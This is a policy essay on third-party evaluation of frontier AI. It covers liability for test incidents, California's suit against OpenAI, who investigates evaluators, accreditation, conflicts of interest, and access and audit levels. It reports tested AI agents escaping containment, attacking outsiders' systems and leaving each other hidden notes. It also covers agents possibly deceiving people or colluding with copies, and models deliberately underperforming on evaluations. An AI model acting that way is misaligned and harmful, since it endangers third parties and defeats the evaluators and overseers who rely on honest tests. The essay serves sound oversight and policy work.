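A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent, but must show that the tester owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. Before July 2026, a tester might have argued that nobody could have foreseen an agent attacking a stranger. That argument is now weak because there have been so many public reports of such attacks. A court could also judge reasonable care against the practices published by the US agencies or Anthropic, even though these are voluntary.

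Victims could still lose, because courts in both countries are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The developer and the evaluator would probably also blame each other. A table of named tasks would help by showing a court who had agreed to do what. It could also expose whichever party failed to do its task, which may be one reason a cautious lawyer would advise against signing such a clear document.

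Developers and evaluators can use contracts to decide which of them bears the cost of an incident. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from certain events. It doesn't reduce what the victim can claim, and it is worth only as much as the party giving it can pay. If a large developer gets a small nonprofit to indemnify it against everything, one bad incident may bankrupt the nonprofit, and the developer will have to pay anyway. It makes more sense for each party to cover failures in its own tasks, with a cap on how much the evaluator must pay. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that developers and evaluators agree on legal protections, access and security in advance. Government evaluators need separate terms. US federal agencies, for example, generally can't promise open-ended indemnities, because the Antideficiency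 Act stops them from committing money that Congress hasn't provided.

Insurance could fill part of the gap, particularly for small evaluators. But many policies exclude deliberate acts, and an insurer might argue that running an attacking model without its filters is deliberate, even if the attack on the victim wasn't. It is safer to settle that question before a claim is made. Insurers could also ask for proof of isolation before each test. With so few incidents on record, though, insurers have little data for setting premiums.

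### California's case against OpenAI

The most prominent attempt to hold a tester responsible in court concerns OpenAI's own tests. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegations that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, and ignored or missed signs of the escape while assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight.

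The state's first claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rests on allegedly misleading safety statements and on agents' access to other organisations' systems. Its second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and its complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Counting each occasion as one violation would bring the penalty to about $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court could instead count each misleading statement and reach a much larger sum.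 The other demands matter more. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. Other states are also pressing the company. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General announced the August subpoena, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 states have joined to demand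 transparency from the company.

The complaint names no outside evaluator, but a win for California could affect evaluators. The nuisance claim is about testing that endangers outsiders, which might include an evaluator's use of a badly secured cyber range. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. An independent evaluator could reply that its tests have more social value than a company's private ones, but this wouldn't excuse skipping cheap precautions.

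The misleading-statement claim may lead a developer's lawyers to prefer vaguer promises, because a detailed description of its controls gives a prosecutor something to compare with its conduct. The figure of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI's own reports to the state. If reporting failures to the authorities mainly produces evidence for a lawsuit, companies will look for failures less eagerly.

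### Would a safe harbour help?

This problem with disclosure is one of the main arguments for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Existing versions protect researchers from the organisations whose systems they test, or from prosecutors. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their public models in good faith. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research, which researchers must carry out in a way designed to avoid harm.

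Neither a developer's promise not to sue nor the Justice Department policy would do much to protect the testers of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had invited their evaluators to test the models, so the evaluators didn't need such a promise. But outsiders whose systems the agents attacked could still sue, because a developer can't waive their claims and the Justice Department policy doesn't stop private lawsuits. A broader safe harbour would need legislation, for example a rule that an evaluator who followed an approved standard is not liable to third parties.

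Without such a rule, a nonprofit with a small budget might refuse to do dangerous tests at all, or leave them to developers with larger legal departments. The rule would also give evaluators a strong reason to adopt the standard.

The objection to treating compliance with a standard as proof of care is that it could excuse carelessness. An evaluator could meet every requirement, overlook an obvious danger that the standard didn't mention, and leave the victim to pay for the damage. Standards for testing AI agents are new, and in July even experienced companies were found to have missed something as basic as an open connection, so it would be premature to rely on compliance alone. Outsiders, who gain least from the test and had no say in it, would also be giving up their rights for everyone else's benefit.

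A narrower design would protect testers that report a mistake but keep them liable for the harm it caused. In a similar American scheme, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI version could reduce fines for testers that search their records, report what they find quickly and share the evidence. Victims could still claim compensation, so testers would keep a financial reason to prevent harm, but they would lose less by being the first to admit a mistake.

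### Who investigates when the evaluator is at fault?

An evaluator normally investigates the developer's model. If the evaluator's own environment has failed, someone else has to investigate the evaluator, and so far that has usually been METR. When AISI announced METR's review of its own incident in August, the two organizations were still working out the scope.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how much the terms of an investigation matter. In their six days at OpenAI, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.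 That statement is useful because readers can at least tell whether something important is missing.

The agreement for METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents looks better. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Both sides must agree to extend the investigation beyond the initial eight weeks, so Anthropic could refuse, though it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

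METR wants such investigations to become normal. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies. They should then look for root causes, such as training runs that reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address them. METR accepts this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

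Those questions suit a developer whose model misbehaved. An inquiry into an evaluator also has to establish who approved the internet connection, what they knew about the model at the time, and why nobody was watching. It isn't clear that anyone independent will be able to investigate this in the Irregular case. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees, but doesn't mention Irregular's engineers or network settings. Irregular has been conducting its own audit. METR may therefore learn a lot about why Claude attacked but less about why the connection was open.

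METR also has several roles to keep separate. While investigating the Hugging Face attack, it was also working with Redwood Research on a separate pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August (Soni and Mehraj, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). In November it agreed to do two more assessments at OpenAI. It also runs its own evaluations, so it has an interest in how strictly people judge evaluators. None of this shows that METR has been lenient, and the pilot review did find new vulnerabilities. But an organization that depends on developers for access, and on other evaluators as colleagues, is in a difficult position if it has to report that one of them was careless.

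METR could have the same problem. At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. But Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so it would be reasonable for another organisation to check METR's records, as METR checks those of others.

A public accident investigator would be better suited to examining serious incidents than evaluators reviewing each other. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes without the airline's permission, and manufacturers contribute technical staff but don't write the conclusions. American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for people to talk openly about what went wrong. A national AI investigator could work similarly, but it would need people who understand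 these systems, many of whom already work for developers or evaluators. In Britain, the investigator would also have to be separate from AISI and the department that runs AISI.

Until such a body exists, the developer and the evaluator can at least agree on the terms of any inquiry in their contract before the first run. They could name an investigator who is not currently working for either of them, require both to keep their records and open them to the investigator, and agree that neither can limit the inquiry to the other's mistakes.

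## Who should be allowed to evaluate?

Nobody needs a licence to test a frontier model. An organisation becomes an evaluator because a developer gives it access or a government sets it up. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, and they describe how an oversight body could recognise outside organisations as fit to assess AI systems. They work for evaluation organisations, so they know the field but would also gain from a bigger and better-funded market.

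An evaluator that runs a high-risk test has to understand the risk, be independent of the developer, and keep the test from leaking or harming outsiders. Many organisations do well on one of these requirements and badly on another.

### Skill, independence and security

Skill in one area is weak evidence of skill in another. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore approve evaluators only for defined categories of work, so that an organisation approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not test cyber capabilities. Dangerous tests also require different skills from one another, since a virologist who can judge whether a genetic sequence is hazardous probably can't build a cyber range.

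UK AISI is skilled and, as a government body, doesn't depend on developers for income, yet its agents attacked strangers. Its staff knew how to restrict a network and would easily have passed an exam on containment. Someone would have had to review the specific test before it ran to find the fault.

Irregular had the skill too, but it was paid by the developers and left a connection open by mistake. A university laboratory might be independent and expert in biology but still keep its results on an ordinary shared network. Security and independence can also conflict, since the safest place to run a dangerous model may be the developer's own computers, where the developer can watch the test.

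Kalkar and colleagues want the body that approves evaluators, or a contractor it trusts, to check the physical and computer security of each organisation and its staff, mainly to protect developers' confidential information. That is necessary, but the check would also have to cover how evaluators contain their tests, since one that keeps every document secure could still run an attacking agent on a machine with an open internet connection.

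Their idea for testing skill could also be used to test containment. Forensic laboratories sometimes receive simulated cases mixed in with real ones, so staff don't know when they are being tested. An approving body could, for example, plant an open connection in a supposedly offline range, with a harmless model inside, and see whether anyone notices. Anthropic and Irregular both missed an open connection of this kind.

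### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the closest thing evaluators have to a common standard of independence (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, version 1, December 2025). It sets terms for an evaluation, such as enough time to do the work, and includes rules on conflicts of interest. Adopting it is voluntary and doesn't show that an evaluator is competent.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, reports early adoption of AEF-1 and points to work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Staff of all three helped write the standard, so this isn't yet evidence that others have adopted it. An evaluator's adoption also doesn't bind the developer, and SecureBio still got far less time with GPT-6 Astra than AEF-1 recommends.

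Opinions differ on the conflict-of-interest rules. Kalkar and colleagues call the rule on shareholdings strong guidance. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the standard makes evaluators captured by the industry look independent. The table's last column lists suggested repairs, which come from neither source.

| Source of conflict | Rule in AEF-1 | Gap, according to Bak-Coleman | Possible repair |
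|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | Staff step aside if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity | Too lenient on family, friends and colleagues | Declare other close ties, and let an outsider decide who steps aside |
| Jobs | A check on employment | Misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers | A waiting period before and after the evaluation |
| Rival developers | Disclose a competitor's ownership | Does not expressly bar control by a competitor | Bar it |
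| Donors | No disclosure of their stakes | Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies | Publish large donors' AI holdings |
| Future access | None that solves the problem | The hope of another invitation can shape today's report | Take the next invitation out of the developer's hands |

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented evaluator called Andy. Andy gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who works there, and founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the company. While Andy is evaluating its model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The equity rule should cover her shares if siblings count as immediate family, but it wouldn't cover the job offer.

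Most of these gaps could probably be fixed by adding a few sentences to the standard. The evaluator's interest in future access is harder to address, because an evaluator can disclose everything and still want to be invited back. A promise to behave well won't solve this, and neither will a standard that lets the developer choose the evaluator.

### The European scoring proposal

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, is working on its own criteria. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office aims to create a system for scoring outside evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and skill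 in evaluation, and should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

The participants' feedback was largely positive, though they asked for clarification of the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office picked the participants for their experience evaluating such models and their standing in AI governance. This makes sense, but some may have been commenting on how the Office would later score their own organisations. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

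A score suits independence better than a pass or fail, because an evaluator that gets a tenth of its income from a developer is more independent than one that gets nine tenths. But if the Office adds the scores for skill and independence together, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence does as well as one with 6 for each. It would be safer to set a minimum for each score and refuse any evaluator that falls below either.

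"Operational influence" could also be a demanding criterion. Developers now commonly decide when an evaluation starts, how long it lasts and which version of the model the evaluator sees, and few current evaluators would do well if the criterion were read strictly. The published summary of the workshop mentions qualification and independence but not containment, so an evaluator could presumably score highly on both and still be unsafe to trust with an attacking model.

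### How conflicts of interest arise

The developer usually chooses the evaluator, often pays it, and can decline to invite it back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Her account is second-hand, and she didn't name the evaluators or a finding that they softened. But evaluators are under pressure whenever they think a developer might shut them out over their findings, even if it has never threatened to and never would.

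Refusing the developer's money helps less than it seems to, because the evaluator still needs access and has to get its income from somewhere else. The post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members to a network of charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. An evaluator whose donor owns part of an AI company has an indirect financial tie to that company.

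People also move between organisations in this network. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman takes such careers as signs of capture, though someone who has left a developer may also be its harshest critic. These careers show that the evaluators, their funders and the developers know each other well, but he would need examples of biased findings to show that this has affected the results.

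A tie to a rival can bias an evaluator against the company being tested. A former OpenAI employee who kept shares in the company might gain if Anthropic had to delay a model. Rules that cover only shares in the company being tested would miss this conflict.

A developer can influence an evaluation through its power over its own staff. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator that depends on honest conversations with a developer's staff will learn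 less if those staff fear for their jobs.

A more familiar problem arises when an evaluator has other business with the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced a partnership that would create a full evaluation practice. Accenture also helps large companies adopt Anthropic's models, a business the two firms had expanded in December 2025. Accenture could probably meet high security standards and hire the necessary experts. But a harsh report on Claude could hurt sales elsewhere in the firm, so its evaluators would need strong protection from pressure by its sales staff.

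The usual argument for letting people with ties to AI developers evaluate models is that hardly anyone else has the skill or the access, and this is largely true. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be, so a rule against ever hiring such people would make evaluations worse.

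A waiting period would keep most of the benefit. American law similarly bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. A former employee of an AI developer could evaluate other developers' models as soon as they had sold any shares in their old employer, but would wait a year or two before evaluating the old employer's models.

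The shortage of qualified evaluators is a weaker defence of letting developers choose who evaluates their models. Even if only five organisations in the world can test a model for some biological risk, someone other than the developer can choose among them. The access argument is also partly circular, because evaluators gain experience with frontier models through access that developers control.

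Even evaluators with no financial ties may share the developers' assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, which found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. If evaluators and developers attend the same conferences and worry about the same risks, they may overlook the same problems. Choosing evaluators from different backgrounds might fix this in a way that recusal can't.

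### Five ways of choosing

The table compares five ways of choosing evaluators for high-risk tests. Real schemes can combine them.

| Method | Who pays | Who can remove an evaluator | What would probably go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Developer | Evaluators go easy on it to keep access |
| Public register | Developer | The registrar, for breaking registration rules | People mistake a listing for proof of quality |
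| Accreditation | Developer | The accrediting body | The developer picks the most lenient accredited evaluator |
| Assignment by a regulator | Developers, through a fee or common fund | The regulator or fund | Slow assignments, and evaluators afraid of the regulator instead |
| Government testing only | Taxpayers | Ministers or legislators | Too little capacity, political pressure and no second opinion |

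In most outside testing today, the developer chooses the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated given the work of the government institutes, though they also need the developer's cooperation. Developers can keep control even when the government is involved. Under an earlier agreement with the US institute, the data company Scale AI ran tests and the government helped create the benchmarks, but developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute, according to Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*.

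Letting developers choose which evaluations to publish causes problems even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluation by luck. If the developer commissions three independent evaluations and publishes only the best, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five evaluations, it is about 67%. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could similarly take a security to another rating agency if the first refused to give it a top rating. Publicly recording each AI evaluation before it starts would make selective publication much harder, because people would ask about missing reports.

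A public register, such as the one California will set up for AI auditors, is cheap and shows which evaluators are active. It could also list each evaluator's owners, donors and customers, and any containment failures. But it gives little protection by itself, since an organisation can fill in a form correctly and still be bad at evaluating.

Kalkar and colleagues would have the accrediting body check quality by reviewing some evaluations at random, along with those that have high consequences or drew credible complaints. The body could accept the work, demand corrections or find it materially deficient, and evaluators with serious or repeated problems would stop receiving new assignments. This would remove the worst evaluators, but a developer could still choose a favorable one from the rest, so Kalkar and colleagues also want to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators.

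Under one proposal, developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund. Accredited evaluators bid for each job with a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee first checks whether each bid is good enough, then compares prices. The developer can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but can't choose a replacement. The fund pays as the work reaches agreed stages, whatever the result, and evaluators get no bonus for finding more failures. The fund also keeps a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original evaluator can veto.

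Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but who runs the pool matters. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial money. That might be the fastest way to start, but the Forum belongs to the developers. A voluntary fund can also run out. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and the board still depends on Meta for further funding.

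Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate. Financial auditors in the US already face a similar rule. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen sold consulting services to the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors' work.

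They also model their fund on the audit board, because listed companies must pay fees to support it. But those fees pay for the board's inspectors, and a listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor through a committee of its directors. The proposal would therefore restrict AI developers more than American law restricts listed companies. There is a reasonable case for this, because investors eventually find out if a company has no money, whereas hardly anyone outside the developer can check whether a model's biological abilities were as limited as a report claimed.

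The proposal's main weakness is speed. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months, and evaluators now often get less than two weeks with one. A committee could take longer than that to read the bids. Assigning several evaluators to a developer for a year or two, then rotating them, would be more practical because contracts, security checks and test environments would be ready before the next model arrives.

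A common fund would also create a single powerful customer. An evaluator that has a dispute with one developer today can still work for the others, but one that has a dispute with the fund might lose all its work. The fund would need to publish reasons for its choices and allow appeals, and evaluators should be free to accept other funding if they disclose it.

Allowing only governments to test would remove the commercial pressure, and classified tests probably have to stay with them. But governments have their own interests, such as wanting their country's AI industry to succeed, and a new minister can change an institute's priorities. Outsiders would also struggle to remove a careless government evaluator. After the AISI incident, Anthropic and OpenAI could have withdrawn their models, but neither was in a neutral position to judge AISI, and withdrawing would have ended some of the most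 expert testing in the world.

For high-risk tests, the best system would probably accredit evaluators separately for each category of work and have someone other than the developer assign them. It would deny accreditation to any evaluator with inadequate containment, whatever its other strengths. Developers should remain free to hire additional evaluators, as long as those evaluators' reports don't count as independent.

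### Would strict rules leave too few evaluators?

To estimate roughly how many evaluators would be needed, suppose five developers each release a model every two months, or 30 releases a year. If two evaluators test each release in each of three areas, such as cyber, biology and autonomous behaviour, that makes 180 evaluations a year. If each evaluation takes AEF-1's 20 business days, one team could do about 12 a year, so the work would take 15 full-time teams.

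A field with a few dozen organisations might be able to supply fifteen teams. But the teams can't substitute for one another, and demand may spike when several developers release models in the same month. If strict rules left only one approved organisation for biology, it would be hard to suspend even after a serious mistake. Minor updates could get lighter tests, which would considerably reduce the number of teams needed.

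Rules can also make the wrong methods permanent. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An accrediting body that required one method might exclude evaluators who were close to finding a better one. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that accrediting bodies start with what they can check now, such as expertise and quality control, and require particular methods only after someone has shown that they work.

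Academic researchers would find the paperwork hardest. A professor with two students has no compliance department and may not be able to afford a secure facility. Yet academics are among those least likely to share the developers' interests, and they can spend years on a question that a commercial evaluator would drop after a week. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the November paper, argued that outside evaluators can bring more depth, breadth and independence than companies that write and grade their own tests.

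The rules should therefore depend on how dangerous the test is. Nobody should need approval to question a public chatbot that has its safeguards on. An academic who wants a model without filters should have to meet the same containment standard as everybody else, because an attack on a stranger's website does the same harm whether it comes from a company or a university. Any law should also make clear that developers may talk to people who aren't on the list of accredited evaluators. Otherwise developers could use the list as an excuse to turn everyone else away.

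Small groups could take part in evaluations without each building a secure facility. Kalkar and colleagues would let specialists work in a consortium, with one lead organisation accountable for the whole evaluation, and would reserve part of the common fund for training and new entrants. A university biologist could then design a test and interpret the answers while an accredited laboratory runs the model. The biologist would need a guaranteed right to disagree with the laboratory in the final report, because otherwise the arrangement would add little independence.

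## How much must an evaluator be able to see?

An evaluator who can only ask a finished model questions often can't tell whether the model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They argue that evaluators usually get too little of each, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed.

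Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send queries and read the outputs, which may include the model's written reasoning. Access to a version without safeguards is still black-box if evaluators see only its outputs. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. With white-box access, evaluators can read and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and can calculate how small changes inside the model would alter its output.

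The information an evaluator may need covers the training data, the set-up in which the public will use the model, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. A simple example is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything. If those instructions forbid the model to discuss a topic, its failure to answer questions about that topic doesn't show that it is unable to.

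### How a low score can mislead

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 40 hacking tasks, and the model can solve 30 of them. Of those 30, it refuses ten, fails eight because the evaluator's prompts and tools are worse than the developer's, and deliberately fails four. Fine-tuning on solved examples would bring out the skill it withheld on those four. The numbers are invented, but each of these problems occurs in real tests.

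| What the evaluator lacks | Tasks solved | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 40 | The score matches the model's ability |
| A version without safeguards | 20 of 40 | The model refuses ten tasks |
| Information about the developer's prompts and tools | 22 of 40 | The evaluator's own set-up fails on eight |
| Permission to fine-tune | 26 of 40 | The model holds back on four |
| Time for a second attempt | 18 of 40 | The evaluator can't improve the prompts or fine-tune |
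| All of these | 8 of 40 | All the problems add up |

An evaluator who reported 8 out of 40 would badly underestimate the model, even though the score was accurate. Even a small disclosure, such as that the developer's own testers had solved 28 tasks, would prompt the evaluator to look for a fault in the set-up. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI gave METR a written assurance in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance reveals almost no secrets, but the evaluator has to trust the developer.

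Grey-box access helps evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999^500). An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works best for short answers that the evaluator can write out in advance, and less well for a long cyberattack, which a model could carry out in many ways.

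### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the parts of access into three levels, each including everything in the level before. They match these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice, but it describes three standards that a developer might use to meet the requirement.

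| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and versions without safeguards, written reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, hazardous topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
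| AL3 | Adds activations, custom training methods and the filters themselves | Adds detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capabilities, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 now, because most of the remaining security risk is manageable with existing tools.

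The match with the Code is their own interpretation. For example, the Code requires access to the least restricted versions for monitoring after release, and they infer that evaluators should get the same versions before release because the cost and risk are similar. They also judge what counts as best practice or state of the art partly by what developers have already given someone. This keeps the levels realistic, but if every developer withheld something, withholding it would look like normal practice.

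The access levels differ little in how much time they give evaluators. The paper describes AL1 evaluators as too rushed to rerun tests or design new ones, yet its table gives them the same 20-day minimum as AL2. In practice, many evaluators get less time than even AL1 requires. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a week or less.

The labels also vary in meaning. The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues borrows the three levels but places raw written reasoning and system prompts in AL2, whereas the original puts both in AL1. A developer could therefore promise "AL1 access" and leave out two of the things an evaluator most needs, so contracts should list each item separately.

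### From testing a model to auditing a company

A thorough test of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company that made it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs inside the company.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the result no longer applies.
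- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets tools and hours to work alone.
- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model are not.

The Hugging Face attack supports their argument. A tester with unlimited access to OpenAI's finished models would not have discovered that agents were leaving each other notes in an internal service, but an auditor who could read the company's logs and incident records might have noticed.

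One paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices, using secure access to non-public information. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length | Evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
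| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal documents, the company's own statements | No sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | A partial view inside the models, samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff interviews | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own release rules | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
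| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to all models and relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware inspections, tamper-evident logs, surprise visits by several teams | The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly trusts what the company says, an AAL-2 auditor checks samples of it, and an AAL-4 auditor assumes the company may be lying. Brundage and colleagues have AAL-4 in mind for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

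By their account, practice in December 2025 was far from this. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and most of those with privileged access could only send queries. Evaluators concentrated on what models could do and paid little attention to how companies managed risk. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and developers often updated their systems without letting outsiders assess them again. Contracts were confidential and negotiated case by case. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

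In January, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if investment began soon. The assessment that Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November resembles AAL-2 in its length and use of training records. But OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An auditor who meets only staff the company has chosen will find it harder to discover whether the company ignores its own rules.

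The assurance levels are plausible but mostly untested. Nobody has shown how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. A developer could help measure this by planting a few known faults, such as a missing log or a misreported test, and seeing which auditors find them. Each level also bundles length, access and independence together, so an auditor with full access for two weeks doesn't fit any of them. Many of the people who proposed the levels work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, which gives them expertise but also a reason to favour more auditing.

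### What could leak or be misused

Developers worry most about their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't get the weights back. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories and rate how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. They base the ratings on expert judgement and stress that some of the dangers are still hypothetical.

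| Danger | Kinds of access rated high-risk | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Reading the model's internals | Sealed computing environments that nobody can export data from |
| Capability reconstruction: learning how to build a similar model | Training data | Access limited to what the task requires |
| Model manipulation: altering the model or hiding a backdoor in it | Changing the model's internals | No separate entry |
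| Jailbreak: getting past the safeguards | Queries, changing internals | Isolated fine-tuning, short access periods, private reporting of flaws |
| Accidental exposure | Internals, training data, test results | Data-loss prevention, staff training |
| Stolen credentials | The computers that run the model | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions |
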